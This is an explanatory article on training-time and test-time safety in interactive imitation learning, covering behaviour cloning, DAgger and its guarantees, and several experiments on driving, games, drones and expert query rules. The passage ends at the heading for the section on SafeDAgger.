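# Safety during data collection in interactive imitation learning: DAgger and its variants

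## Copying an expert, and the two kinds of safety at stake

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill by copying an expert. It suits tasks that people can do but would struggle to program by hand. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) surveys uses ranging from acrobatic flight with model helicopters to knot-tying by surgical robots. In the simplest form, the expert demonstrates the task and a learning algorithm trains a controller to reproduce the recorded actions. In the interactive form, the partly trained controller also acts during training, and the expert supplies the right action for the situations it gets into. This provides data that ordinary demonstrations lack, but it also lets a partly trained controller operate a car or a robot arm. Safety during training is a separate matter from how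 well the finished controller works.

### A car that learns to keep its lane

Suppose a car has to keep its lane on a straight road. Its *state* at any instant is whatever matters for controlling it: its distance from the centre of the lane, its heading and its speed. Its *action* is a steering angle. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, and the car applies it, say, ten times a second.

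The *expert* is the driver whose steering the car should copy. The expert is usually a human, but Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, notes that it can also be a scripted controller or an already trained policy. The *novice* is the policy in training, typically a neural network. It often can't access the full state and must rely on a camera image or a set of distance readings, while a human driver has much more information.

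The obvious way to train the novice is *behaviour cloning*. The expert drives for a while, and at each time step a computer stores the state $s$ and the action $a$ that the expert chose. Training then searches for the policy whose actions lie closest to the expert's over all $M$ stored pairs. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, the usual measure of closeness is the squared error:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \lVert a_j - \pi(s_j) \rVert^2$$

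This is ordinary supervised learning, with the expert's steering as the label. Once the novice fits the expert's data well, it drives without the expert. The dataset contains none of the novice's own driving.

Copying a driver can work well. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) reports that ALVINN, a neural network at Carnegie Mellon University, learned to steer a modified Chevrolet van in under five minutes by watching a human. The network had one hidden layer of five units and handled paved and unpaved roads at up to 20 miles per hour. Osa and colleagues credit it with driving across North America.

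The founder of comma.ai, a driver-assistance company, had less success with simply predicting a steering angle from a camera image. In *Imitation Learning*, geohot (2023) recalls that the car drove for maybe ten seconds before accumulated error carried it to one side of the lane. The account includes no measurements, but the failure is typical and its cause is well understood.

### How a small error grows

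Supervised learning assumes that test examples come from the same distribution as training examples. A policy breaks that assumption because its actions affect its later inputs. When a novice steers wrongly, it changes what it sees next, whereas a program that mislabels a photograph still gets the same next photograph.

Suppose a lane is 3 metres wide and a car is 1.5 metres wide, the dimensions Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) chose for a driving experiment in *HG-DAgger*. A centred car then has 75 centimetres to spare on each side. Suppose also that the expert never strays more than 20 centimetres from the centre, so every recorded state lies inside that band. If the novice, driving at 20 metres per second from the centre, steers the car one degree off to the left, it drifts sideways at about 35 centimetres per second and leaves the band after roughly 0.6 seconds.

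From then on, the novice has to steer from positions for which it has no examples. A decent guess brings the car back. If the novice doesn't correct, the wheels reach the line a little over two seconds after the original slip, or sooner if it steers further left.

*Covariate shift* is the mismatch between the training states, which come from the expert's driving, and the test states, which come from the novice's. *Compounding error* is the growth of small errors into large ones. Neither requires an especially bad novice. Santana lists many sources for the first error, including a network too small to reproduce the expert's behaviour, sensor noise, delays between command and movement, and a human demonstrator who overshoots a turn and teaches the overshoot. Some deviation will happen, and the data contain very little about what to do afterwards.

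Engineers have long worked around this problem by hand. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski et al., 2016) describes a steering network trained at NVIDIA. According to a summary on the research site cvlibs, the team used images from left and right cameras to simulate an off-centre car, and adjusted the steering labels to match. The training set therefore included corrections that the human driver never had to make.

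### The T²ε bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard mathematical account of the problem, showing that the guarantee for behaviour cloning worsens with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) restates the result in a convenient form.

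Let $T$ be the *horizon*, the number of time steps in one run of the task (a *rollout*). Each step incurs a cost between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a rollout under policy $\pi$. Write $\pi^*$ for the expert. Finally, let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the novice picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the *expert* visits. Then

$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

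In the theorem, each action is either right or wrong, so it helps to imagine the lane-keeping car choosing between left, straight and right instead of setting a continuous steering angle. An engineer would measure the error rate $\epsilon$ by holding back some of the expert's driving from training and checking the novice against it. This doesn't measure how the novice behaves in situations that the expert's driving doesn't cover.

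On the expert's states, the novice makes $T\epsilon$ mistakes per rollout on average. At worst, a mistake leaves the car in unfamiliar states for the rest of the run, at a cost of up to 1 on each of up to $T$ steps. Multiplying the average number of mistakes by the worst-case cost of each gives $T^2\epsilon$.

Suppose $T = 100$, which is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions per second, and $\epsilon = 0.01$. A wrong action costs 1 and a right one costs 0, so the expert's own cost is zero. If the novice's mistakes had no effect on later states, it would make one mistake per rollout on average. The bound is $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$, which is the maximum possible cost and means a mistake on every step. The theorem therefore does not rule out complete failure by a novice that agrees with the expert 99% of the time. Cutting the error rate to 0.001 lowers the bound to 10, but doubling the length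 of the run then raises it to 40.

This is a worst case, and only an unusual novice reaches it. Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, citing an example from the 2010 paper in which the novice's cost equals $(1 - \epsilon T)J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$. With the numbers above, the first term vanishes and the cost is exactly 100. The formula fits a novice whose errors all fall on the first step. On the expert's states, this novice gets only one step in a hundred wrong, always the first, but it never recovers from that error.

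Less contrived cases come out lower. Spread the same 1% evenly over the run, keep the assumption that the first mistake is beyond repair, and the expected number of bad steps drops to about 37. Ross and colleagues also mention an example by Kääriäinen, in which a program learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item and then, at test time, has to work from its own previous output. The expected number of mistakes there is

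$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1 - (1 - 2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

which comes to about 29 for the same $T$ and $\epsilon$. Still, 29 is a long way from 1, and for small $\epsilon$ this expression also grows with the square of $T$.

How far this applies to a real car depends on whether it can recover from mistakes. A ten-centimetre drift within a lane does no harm if the novice steers back, but the bound doesn't account for such recovery. The bound also becomes uninformative once $\epsilon$ reaches $1/T$, because it is then at least as large as the highest cost any policy could incur. At NVIDIA's 30 frames per second, a hundred decisions take little more than three seconds, so on a drive of any length even a tiny error rate makes the bound uninformative. This doesn't mean that cloning will fail, and later theoretical work disputes how often its cost really grows quadratically.

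### Safe while learning, safe afterwards

So far the danger has come after training, when the novice drives alone. *Test-time safety* is how well the novice avoids failure then. *Training-time safety* is how well the car avoids failure during data collection, whether the expert or the novice is steering.

The second kind of safety matters on hardware but hardly matters in a simulator, where a crash only requires a restart. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that learn, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) define safety as keeping risks within stated limits "during learning and operation". They note that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue its original plan.

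In behaviour cloning, only the expert acts during data collection, so collection is exactly as safe as the expert. A human driver may still crash, but learning adds no risk until the novice takes over.

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017), in *DropoutDAgger*, measured the two sides separately on a simulated running robot and a simulated car that must find its way out of a room. The first score was the average reward of the *combined system*, the expert and novice together as they control the robot during data collection. The second was the average reward of the novice alone. Behaviour cloning was perfectly safe by the first score but learned poorly by the second.

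Behaviour cloning gets a perfect safety score by definition, because Menda and colleagues call a method safe if its combined system does as well as it would under behaviour cloning. Reward is also only a rough proxy for safety, since the running robot earns it for distance covered. The poor learning score is more informative. The paper attributes it to data that come only from the expert's normal trajectories, where neighbouring samples are strongly correlated and so add little new information.

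For the lane-keeping car, this means the novice needs examples from off-centre positions, which a good driver won't provide. Kelly and colleagues similarly point out that experts tend to avoid the riskier parts of the state space, so the data are likely to be thin where mistakes are most dangerous. Getting the off-centre examples means moving the car off-centre. An expert could steer it there deliberately, or the novice could be allowed to drift there by itself while the expert shows what the right steering would have been. The second option, unlike the first, produces the states that the novice is prone to reach, but it also gives an undertrained policy some control of a moving car.

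### Exploration, exploitation and the decision rule

In this setting, *exploration* means letting the novice act so that the system reaches new states. *Exploitation* means relying on behaviour already known to work, which during data collection is the expert's. These meanings differ slightly from those in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal and exploitation usually means taking the best action the learner itself has found so far.

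*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) states two assumptions behind the trade-off between safety and learning. If the novice acts, the system will probably leave the expert's usual paths and reach a new state, which may be unsafe. If the expert acts, the system will follow a safe path, probably through states much like those already in the data. Giving the expert control therefore keeps the system safe for the moment but teaches the novice little. The assumption about the expert is less reliable, since even an excellent driver may be unable to avoid a crash that is about to happen.

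At every time step, a *decision rule*, or *gate*, determines which action controls the car. In its basic form, it chooses between the action the expert proposes and the one the novice proposes. The expert's action can go into the dataset as the correct answer even when the car executes the novice's.

Behaviour cloning always lets the expert act. The opposite rule always lets the novice act while the expert only labels states, so early in training a policy that has learned very little drives the car. DAgger, the best-known interactive method, originally chose between the expert and the novice at random, with weighted probabilities, regardless of how dangerous the novice's action was.

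A better rule, and the one Menda and colleagues would ideally use, is to let the novice act whenever the probability of entering an unsafe state is low enough. Near the middle of an empty lane, the novice could then differ from the expert by several degrees of steering and keep control. With a wheel ten centimetres from a concrete barrier, the expert should take over if they differ by the same amount. But computing this probability requires a model of how the car moves and where the unsafe states are, and imitation learning often lacks one. Practical rules instead use what can be observed during the drive, such as the gap between the two proposed actions, the novice's uncertainty about its own action, or a human supervisor's sense that the car is getting into trouble.

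## DAgger and what its guarantee leaves out (2010 to 2011)

DAgger improved on two methods that Ross and Bagnell proposed in 2010, in the paper that established the $T^2\epsilon$ bound for behaviour cloning. Both methods start with the expert in control and gradually hand control to the novice. This lets the expert show the right action in states that the novice's mistakes lead to.

### Handing over control a little at a time

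*Forward training* learns a separate policy for each time step. For the lane-keeping car, the first policy learns by behaviour cloning from the expert's first decision in each run. That policy then steers for one step, the expert takes the wheel, and a second policy learns from what the expert does next. The third policy learns from the states that the first two lead to, and so on up to step $T$. Bagnell (2015) points out in *An Invitation to Imitation* that each policy's inputs have the same distribution in use as in training. If the early policies tend to drift left, the later ones learn how the expert corrects a leftward drift, and errors stop compounding.

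Forward training is hard to use because it needs a separate policy for each time step. At ten decisions per second, ten seconds of driving takes 100 policies and an hour takes 36,000, and each can be trained only after the previous one is ready. If training stops early, the remaining steps have no policy. If the drive has no fixed length, there is no final step at which training would be complete. Ross and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't suit most real applications.

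*SMILe* (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) uses the same controller at every time step, a random mixture that starts as pure expert. In each round, a new novice learns to copy the expert in the states that the current mixture reaches. The novice then takes over a small fraction $\alpha$ of the expert's remaining decisions, so after $n$ rounds the expert still makes a fraction $(1-\alpha)^n$ of all decisions. At the end, the designer removes the expert and scales up the novices' shares so that they sum to one.

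SMILe can stop after any round, but its guarantee requires the policy to change very little each round, with $\alpha$ of order $1/T^2$. It also requires on the order of $T^2 \log T$ rounds, or tens of thousands at $T = 100$, ignoring constant factors. The final controller also chooses at random among policies of uneven quality. Ross and colleagues ran SMILe with $\alpha = 0.1$ for 20 rounds. Under the update rule, the first novice, which learned only from the expert's own driving, makes about 11% of the final controller's decisions, and the twentieth makes about 1.5%.

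### DAgger step by step

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, keeps the old data instead of the old policies, and it returns a single deterministic policy. Each epoch $i$ has four steps:

1. The combined system $\pi_i = \beta_i \pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat{\pi}_i$ controls the car for one or more runs of $T$ steps, where $\hat{\pi}_i$ is the current novice.
2. The expert labels every state the car visits with the action the expert would take there, no matter who was steering.
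3. The new pairs of states and labels join the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, which still holds the pairs from all earlier epochs.
4. A supervised learning algorithm trains the next novice, $\hat{\pi}_{i+1}$, on the whole of $\mathcal{D}$.

After $N$ epochs, the algorithm returns the novice that does best on validation.

Under the formula in the first step, the car executes the expert's action with probability $\beta_i$ at each time step, and otherwise executes the novice's. It never blends the two. If the expert's action is four degrees left and the novice's is four degrees right, the car turns one way or the other instead of going straight.

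Normally $\beta_1 = 1$, so the first epoch is plain behaviour cloning. After that, $\beta$ can shrink by a constant factor each epoch. In the simplest version, $\beta$ is zero from the second epoch onwards, so the novice acts alone.

A scripted controller can easily label every state while the novice drives, but human experts later found it hard to give good steering labels when the car did not respond to their inputs.

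Keeping the old data stops the novice from forgetting earlier situations and stabilizes training. If every epoch adds the same amount of data, the 20th batch makes up only 5% of the total, so successive novices differ less and less.

Choosing among the novices DAgger has trained requires measuring each one's error in the states it reaches by itself, which held-out data from expert driving doesn't measure. The best novice isn't necessarily the last, although Bagnell says that taking the last is often simplest and good enough.

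### No-regret learning and the theorem

DAgger's guarantee comes from *online learning*, a branch of machine learning that doesn't assume a fixed distribution of examples. In each round, the learner commits to a policy and only then finds out the loss function for that round, which an adversary may have chosen. No learner can promise a low loss under those conditions. It can promise to do nearly as well, on average, as the best single policy that someone could have picked with knowledge of all the rounds. The shortfall is the average *regret*, and an algorithm is *no-regret* if the shortfall goes to zero as the rounds accumulate:

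$$\frac{\ell_1(\hat{\pi}_1) + \dots + \ell_N(\hat{\pi}_N)}{N} \;\leq\; \min_{\pi \in \Pi} \frac{\ell_1(\pi) + \dots + \ell_N(\pi)}{N} + \gamma_N, \qquad \gamma_N \to 0$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of policies the learner can choose from, such as all linear controllers, and $\ell_i$ is the loss in round $i$.

Ross and colleagues treat each DAgger epoch as one round. The loss $\ell_i(\pi)$ measures how poorly policy $\pi$ matches the expert on the states from epoch $i$. Retraining on all the data is then an online learning strategy called *follow the leader*, which picks the policy with the lowest total loss over all rounds so far.

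Once $\beta$ is close to zero, $\hat{\pi}_i$ reaches the states from epoch $i$ on its own, so $\ell_i(\hat{\pi}_i)$ is that novice's loss in actual use. The no-regret property keeps the average of these losses close to what the best fixed policy achieves on the collected data. At least one novice must do at least as well as the average, and that novice is the one to return.

Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of epochs of order $uT$ (ignoring logarithmic factors), at least one of the novices satisfies

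$$J(\hat{\pi}) \leq J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average loss that any single policy in $\Pi$ achieves over the states from all $N$ epochs. The constant $u$ is the most that one wrong action can worsen the total outcome if the expert then takes over. The last term stays bounded as $T$ grows, so the whole bound grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$, provided that $u$ and $\epsilon_N$ stay small.

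The proof assumes that the loss is bounded, at least as large as the error rate, and *strongly convex*, which means roughly that it curves upwards like a bowl with a single lowest point. The squared error of a linear controller, with a penalty on large weights, has that shape, but the loss of a neural network as a function of its weights generally doesn't. Bagnell writes that formal results exist only for learners such as linear predictors, kernel machines and Gaussian processes, but that the approach works remarkably well in practice with other learners.

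$\beta$ must also shrink at least exponentially, at a rate that doesn't depend on $T$. The basic theorem assumes an unlimited number of runs in each epoch. With a fixed number, the epochs required rise to order $u^2T^2\log(1/\delta)$ for a guarantee that holds with probability $1-\delta$.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that $\epsilon_N$ will be small. As Bagnell puts it, either the supervised learning problem becomes too hard to solve or one of the novices does well. DAgger's dataset covers more varied situations than the expert's own driving, including those that follow early mistakes, so a simple policy may fit it less well. DAgger's linear bound is lower than the bound for cloning only if these extra states don't raise the error rate too much. For instance, a cloned policy with an error rate of 0.001 has a bound of 10 at $T = 100$. If DAgger's best policy errs on 3% of its wider dataset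 and $u = 5$, its bound is 15 plus the constant.

### The cost of one wrong action

To define $u$ precisely, take a state $s$ that the novice reaches at time $t$. Let $Q^{\pi^*}_{T-t+1}(s, \pi^*)$ be the expected cost of the rest of the run if the expert drives all of it. Let $Q^{\pi^*}_{T-t+1}(s, a)$ be the expected cost if the car first executes some action $a$ and the expert drives from then on. The theorem requires that

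$$Q^{\pi^*}_{T-t+1}(s,a) - Q^{\pi^*}_{T-t+1}(s,\pi^*) \leq u$$

for every action $a$, every time $t$ and every state the novice can reach.

The constant $u$ enters the bound through a comparison of runs in which the novice acts for the first $k$ steps and the expert finishes. The cost is the expert's at $k = 0$ and the novice's at $k = T$. Raising $k$ by one changes who makes a single decision, which adds at most $u$ to the cost if the two disagree and nothing otherwise. They disagree with probability $\epsilon$ on average, where $\epsilon$ is the novice's error rate in the states it visits itself. Over all $T$ changes, the extra cost is therefore at most $uT\epsilon$.

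In the middle of an empty lane, a tenth of a second of bad steering moves the car a few centimetres, and the expert soon steers it back. The harm from the mistake then doesn't depend on how long the drive is. *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal, 2025), a set of notes on a lecture by Bagnell, compares walking across a flat field with walking along a narrow mountain ridge. A walker who missteps one time in ten may be fine on the field, but the same error rate is catastrophic on the ridge.

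If even the expert cannot recover from an early mistake, that mistake can incur a cost of 1 on every remaining step, so $u$ approaches $T$. The bound $uT\epsilon$ then becomes $T^2\epsilon$, and DAgger's advantage over behaviour cloning disappears. With $T = 100$ and an error rate of 0.01, the extra cost is at most 1 if $u = 1$ and at most 5 if $u = 5$. If $u = 100$, the bound is 100, which is the same useless bound as for cloning. Later theory keeps this condition, usually under the name *recoverability* and with the symbol $\mu$. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) both credit DAgger with a better dependence on the horizon only where mistakes are recoverable.

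Because $u$ is a maximum, a single dangerous spot can raise it. If a road is forgiving for nearly its whole length but passes one unguarded drop that the novice can reach, the drop determines $u$. A large $u$ also increases the number of epochs in the theorem, so the guarantee requires the most rounds of data collection on tasks where a mistake does lasting harm. At $T = 100$, $uT$ is 100 if $u = 1$ but 10,000 if $u = 100$.

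The definition of cost also matters. If the only cost is disagreement with the expert, $u$ is never more than 1, even next to a cliff, because the expert can't disagree with itself after taking over. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, point out that methods like DAgger treat all disagreements with the expert driver near a cliff edge as equally bad. If the expert simply goes straight on once the car is over the edge, such a method may learn to drive off immediately, because the expert is then easy to imitate. Even the finished policy can therefore be unsafe while rarely disagreeing with the expert.

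### Racing, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task. In *Super Tux Kart*, a 3D racing game, a human expert supplied joystick positions between −1 and 1, and the novice steered a kart moving at fixed speed. The novice was a linear controller that set the steering five times a second from the colours of a game image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. Each method collected one lap of data, about 1,000 points, in each of 20 iterations, and the score was the average number of falls per lap.

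Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more expert laps, because those laps were much alike and contained few recoveries. Bagnell puts behaviour cloning's average at three to four falls per lap. SMILe still fell about twice per lap after 20 iterations. DAgger almost never fell after five iterations and never fell after 15.

Ross and colleagues set $\beta = 0$ after the first iteration of DAgger, so the novice alone drove 19 of the 20 training laps. They don't report the falls on those laps separately. But the novice on the second lap was a freshly cloned policy, and such policies fell several times per lap in testing, so it presumably fell in training too. Falling did no harm, because the game put the kart back in the middle of the track.

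In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the consequences of its actions exactly. The novice used 27,152 yes-or-no features of the screen and recent play to choose a combination of four buttons (left, right, jump and speed). Each iteration collected 5,000 data points, enough for about 33 complete stages. The score was the average distance Mario covered on a randomly generated stage before he died, ran out of time or finished. The maximum distance was 4,200 to 4,300.

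The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its data contained no examples of getting free. DAgger's novices also got stuck, but the expert labelled those positions and later novices learned to jump out of them. DAgger beat SMILe and every setting of SEARN, an earlier method that also mixes policies.

| DAgger's schedule in the Mario experiment | Result after 20 iterations |
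|---|---|
| Novice acts alone from the second iteration | 2,980 |
| $\beta$ halves at each iteration | 3,030 |
| $\beta$ falls by 10% at each iteration | Slower, still improving |

The difference between the first two schedules is small. Ross and colleagues suggest that the unaided novice spent much of the early data collection stuck in the same places, and that occasional expert actions freed Mario and produced more varied data. This fits their stated reason for including $\beta$, that the first few novices make many mistakes and visit states that won't matter once the policy improves. They introduced $\beta$ to get better data and don't mention safety.

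The third task was to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using the program's guess at the previous letter as a clue to the next. The dataset had about 6,600 words and 52,000 characters in ten parts, nine for training and one for testing. A classifier that treated each letter separately got 82% of characters right. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger reached 85.5%. Two settings of SEARN did about as well as DAgger. The gains are modest, probably because a wrong guess affects only a small part of the next input, while a wrong turn in a kart changes the whole view.

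The three experiments support the claim that DAgger trains better policies than cloning does. They provide no evidence about safety during data collection, because failures had no lasting consequences and none of the scores covered the collection runs.

### Why β is not a safety device

A slowly shrinking $\beta$ reduces the novice's share of the driving early on, while the novice is still weak. But as Menda and colleagues note, the coin toss does not depend on the state of the car, so even a highly unsafe action by the novice goes ahead with probability $1-\beta_i$.

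In their 2017 experiments they started $\beta$ at 1 and multiplied it by 0.63 after each epoch. The chance that the novice acts on three given steps in a row is $(1-\beta)^3$:

| Epochs completed | $\beta$ | Chance that the novice acts three steps running |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

If the lane-keeping car is travelling at 20 metres per second, ten centimetres from a concrete wall, and the novice steers it one degree towards the wall and holds that course, it hits the wall in about 0.3 seconds. That is three steps at ten decisions per second. After five epochs, the probability that the novice controls the car for all three steps is 0.73, whether the car is beside a wall or in the middle of an empty road.

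The expert may not be able to help much in the remaining cases either. When $\beta$ is 0.10, the expert keeps control for an average of 1.1 steps before the coin flip returns control to the learner. That is about a tenth of a second, which gives a driver little time to turn a car away from a wall.

Keeping $\beta$ high would help, but it would have to stay above about 0.78 to keep the chance of three novice steps in a row below 1%. The expert would then make nearly four in five decisions everywhere on the road, including places where the novice could do no harm. The novice would seldom get far enough off course to produce the data that DAgger is meant to collect, and the learning guarantee would no longer apply.

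DAgger's guarantee requires the expert to give up almost all control during data collection, whether or not the novice is ready to take over. Ross and colleagues show that the distribution of states reached by the combined system differs from that reached by the novice alone by at most $2T\beta_i$. Since the greatest possible difference is 2, this bound is informative only when $\beta_i$ is below $1/T$. In a run of 100 steps, the expert must make fewer than one decision in a hundred for the data to count in the proof as a fair sample of the states the novice would reach alone.

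The theorem also does not limit the damage done before a good policy is found. It bounds the expected cost of only the best of the $N$ novices. The regret bound covers all of them, but it limits only their average disagreement with the expert. An average disagreement of about 2% over 100 epochs is compatible with one epoch in which the novice gets every action wrong and 99 in which it errs 1% of the time. If the bad epoch comes first and the novice wrecks the car, the other 99 cannot take place. The analysis assumes that a new run can always start, as it can in a game.

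In the 2014 paper, Ross and Bagnell addressed the cliff problem with AggreVaTe, a variant of DAgger that trains on the cost of the expert's recovery as well as on the states that the novice reaches. AggreVaTe lets the current policy drive until a random moment, tries an action, and then gives the expert control for the rest of the run to measure the action's cost. The actions it tries include driving off the cliff, unless the expert can estimate the cost of doing so in advance. Ross and Bagnell write that they care only about the final policy, not about the cost of the actions explored along the way.

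## First robots and SafeDAgger (2012 to 2016)

A bad novice does no damage when it drives a kart off the track in a racing game, but on a real robot it can break the machine or hurt someone. The expert is also often a person who tires and reacts late. In an early DAgger experiment on a flying robot, a human pilot stepped in before a crash. Other researchers looked for automatic ways to decide when a robot should hand over control or ask for help, and this work led to SafeDAgger.

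### Learning to fly between trees

*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) used DAgger to teach a 420-gram drone to fly through woodland. The drone had one front-facing camera and moved forward at a fixed speed and height. The expert was a pilot with a joystick, and the novice was a linear controller that, about ten times a second, turned image features such as edges and apparent motion into a command to move left or right.

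The pilot flew the drone in the first epoch. After that the novice flew, and a computer recorded the pilot's joystick movements as labels without sending them to the drone. The pilot could easily tell whether to go left or right, but not how sharply, because the drone didn't respond. The recorded turns therefore tended to be too sharp, and a novice that copied them could quickly get worse. Ross and colleagues added a line to the pilot's camera view that slid sideways with the joystick and showed roughly where the drone would have gone.

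The pilot also had trouble reacting in time. If the drone suddenly swerved towards a tree, the correction came late and was often inaccurate. The team therefore let the pilot label the flight afterwards, from a replay at a third of the original speed. This improved the labels but did not make the flight safer. To prevent crashes, the pilot could take over or force an emergency landing, and outdoors a light tether restrained the drone.

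DAgger needs labels from all the states the novice reaches, including the ones around a crash, but these precautions changed the data because the pilot cut short flights that were heading for a crash. Ross and colleagues argue that DAgger's guarantee still holds if training can find a policy that stays inside the region where the pilot lets the novice fly. The outdoor flights don't show that this condition held, since even the final controllers failed every 40 to 50 metres on average.

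Indoors, the drone flew at 0.35 metres per second among plastic trees, in 11 fixed layouts with at most two obstacles each. After three epochs it cleared every layout without help. The outdoor tests were harder:

| | Park | Dense forest |
|---|---|---|
| Tree density | One per 12 × 12 m | One per 3 × 3 m |
| Flying speed | About 1 m/s | About 1.5 m/s |
| Training flights | 1 km | 1.2 km |
| Test flights of the final novice | 800 m | 400 m |
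| Final novice's average distance per failure | About 50 m | About 40 m |
| The same, ignoring foliage and the camera's narrow view | About 120 m | 120 m |
| Pilot's average distance per failure | No failure in over 220 m | About 80 m |

The forest drone was a newer model with a sharper camera, so the two columns don't isolate the effect of tree density. In the park, the camera's narrow view caused 29.3% of failures. Typically the drone turned away from one tree, saw another, turned back and hit the first one sideways. More labels can't do much to prevent these collisions, because the camera doesn't show the tree the drone is about to hit. Branches, leaves and other obstacles that were hard to see caused a further 31.7% of failures.

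After one epoch, the drone sometimes flew into large trees in plain view, but it rarely did after later epochs. The first novice was a behaviour clone, so the improvement is some evidence for DAgger. But the later novices also had more data, and Ross and colleagues don't compare them with a clone trained on the same amount of piloted flight. In the forest, performance dipped after the second epoch before it recovered, so a new novice may fly worse than the one before it.

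The paper reports that the drone avoided more than 680 trees over 3.4 kilometres, counting a tree as avoided if it passed from inside the camera's view to the edge of the image. In the park, the drone steered by more than a quarter of its full range for only 41% of the trees it avoided, compared with 54% for the pilot.

Ross and colleagues don't report how many takeovers, emergency landings and crashes occurred during the outdoor training flights. At the failure rates in the table, the test flights alone would have included about 26 failures. A light, tethered drone flying at walking pace can survive that many failures, but a car on a road can't. The pilot's takeover was a precaution here, but it became the decision rule in HG-DAgger in 2018.

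### Asking the expert only when necessary

The drone's pilot had to watch and label everything. Several methods instead let the robot work out when it needs the expert.

Confidence-Based Autonomy is two years older than DAgger. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2014; first published in 2009) describes a robot that chooses among a few fixed actions. It acts alone only if its current state is close to an earlier demonstration and its classifier is confident about the action. A state is close if it is within three times the average distance between neighbouring examples. Each decision boundary has its own confidence threshold, which is the classifier's average confidence when it made mistakes on held-out data. If that average was 0.7, confidence must exceed 0.7 for the robot to act alone.

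When either condition fails, the robot pauses and waits for a demonstration. The expert can also correct an action after the robot has taken it. The dataset then pairs the correction with the state in which the robot made the mistake, which may have occurred some time before the mistake became obvious.

Chernova and Veloso tested this on a simulated car that drove at 60 miles per hour through slower traffic and could stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. All five versions started from the same 300 demonstrations.

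| How the demonstrations were chosen | Total demonstrations | Test time spent in collision |
|---|---|---|
| Expert guesses what the car needs | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Car asks, with one fixed confidence threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Car asks, with several adjustable thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Expert only corrects mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Car asks, with adjustable thresholds, and expert corrects mistakes | 703 | 0% |

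The last two versions drove equally well after training, but the car collided 278 times during training with corrections alone and 188 times when it could also ask for help. Asking for help prevented about a third of the collisions but required 156 more demonstrations. These collision counts directly measure safety during training, which the early DAgger papers did not do.

Even so, 188 collisions would be far too many on a road. The remaining collisions came from actions the car took with high confidence, which the test lets through. The simulator also stopped while the car waited for an answer, whereas a real car at 60 miles per hour travels about 27 metres every second and cannot safely pause in traffic. The only expert was one of the two authors.

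Kim and Pineau (2013), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Imitation Learning*, objected that DAgger puts the robot and its surroundings at unnecessary risk, especially early in training, because it doesn't let the expert intervene. Their own method starts by measuring how unfamiliar a state is. For a state $s$ and a dataset $D$ of $n$ earlier states, it computes

$$\text{MMD}(s, D) = \left[ k(s,s) - \frac{2}{n}\sum_{s' \in D} k(s,s') + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{s',\,s'' \in D} k(s',s'') \right]^{1/2}$$

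where $k$ is a similarity score that is highest for identical states. The middle term subtracts twice the average similarity between the new state and the old ones, so a state unlike anything in the data gets a high value. Despite its name, maximum mean discrepancy compares states, and has nothing to do with the discrepancy between the expert's action and the novice's.

The method trains a separate policy in each epoch and uses the one whose data are closest to the current state. If the distance to those data exceeds a threshold $\alpha$, the robot asks the expert. It then executes and stores the expert's action only if that action differs from the novice's by more than a second threshold, $\gamma$. If the distance is within $\alpha$, the novice acts without any check, even when its action is badly wrong.

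In one simulation, a car had to speed up from 2 to 7 metres per second. DAgger's novices exceeded 16 metres per second, and DAgger needed at least 800 demonstrated actions to nearly match what the new method achieved with about 200. Kim and Pineau then trained a robotic wheelchair to get past three obstacles on a laboratory track. The wheelchair could do this without help after three epochs with the new method, compared with seven with DAgger. In another test, it had to change places with a pedestrian in a narrow passage.

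For the wheelchair, Kim and Pineau set $\alpha$ to zero to protect the pedestrian. This turned off the familiarity test, which saves the expert's effort, so the expert supplied an action at every step. The wheelchair used that action whenever it differed from the learner's by more than $\gamma$. The results support comparing the two actions directly, but they don't show that the familiarity test is safe.

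SHIV (2016) also looks for unfamiliar states but trains only one policy. It uses a one-class support vector machine, which estimates a boundary around the existing data, and asks for labels when the robot's distance from that boundary indicates high risk. In tests on simulated driving, simulated grasping among clutter and real surgical needle insertion, SHIV needed up to 70% fewer queries than DAgger. That figure measures the expert's workload and doesn't count failures. Kelly and colleagues similarly said later that earlier work with human experts had mainly tried to reduce the number of queries.

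### How SafeDAgger works

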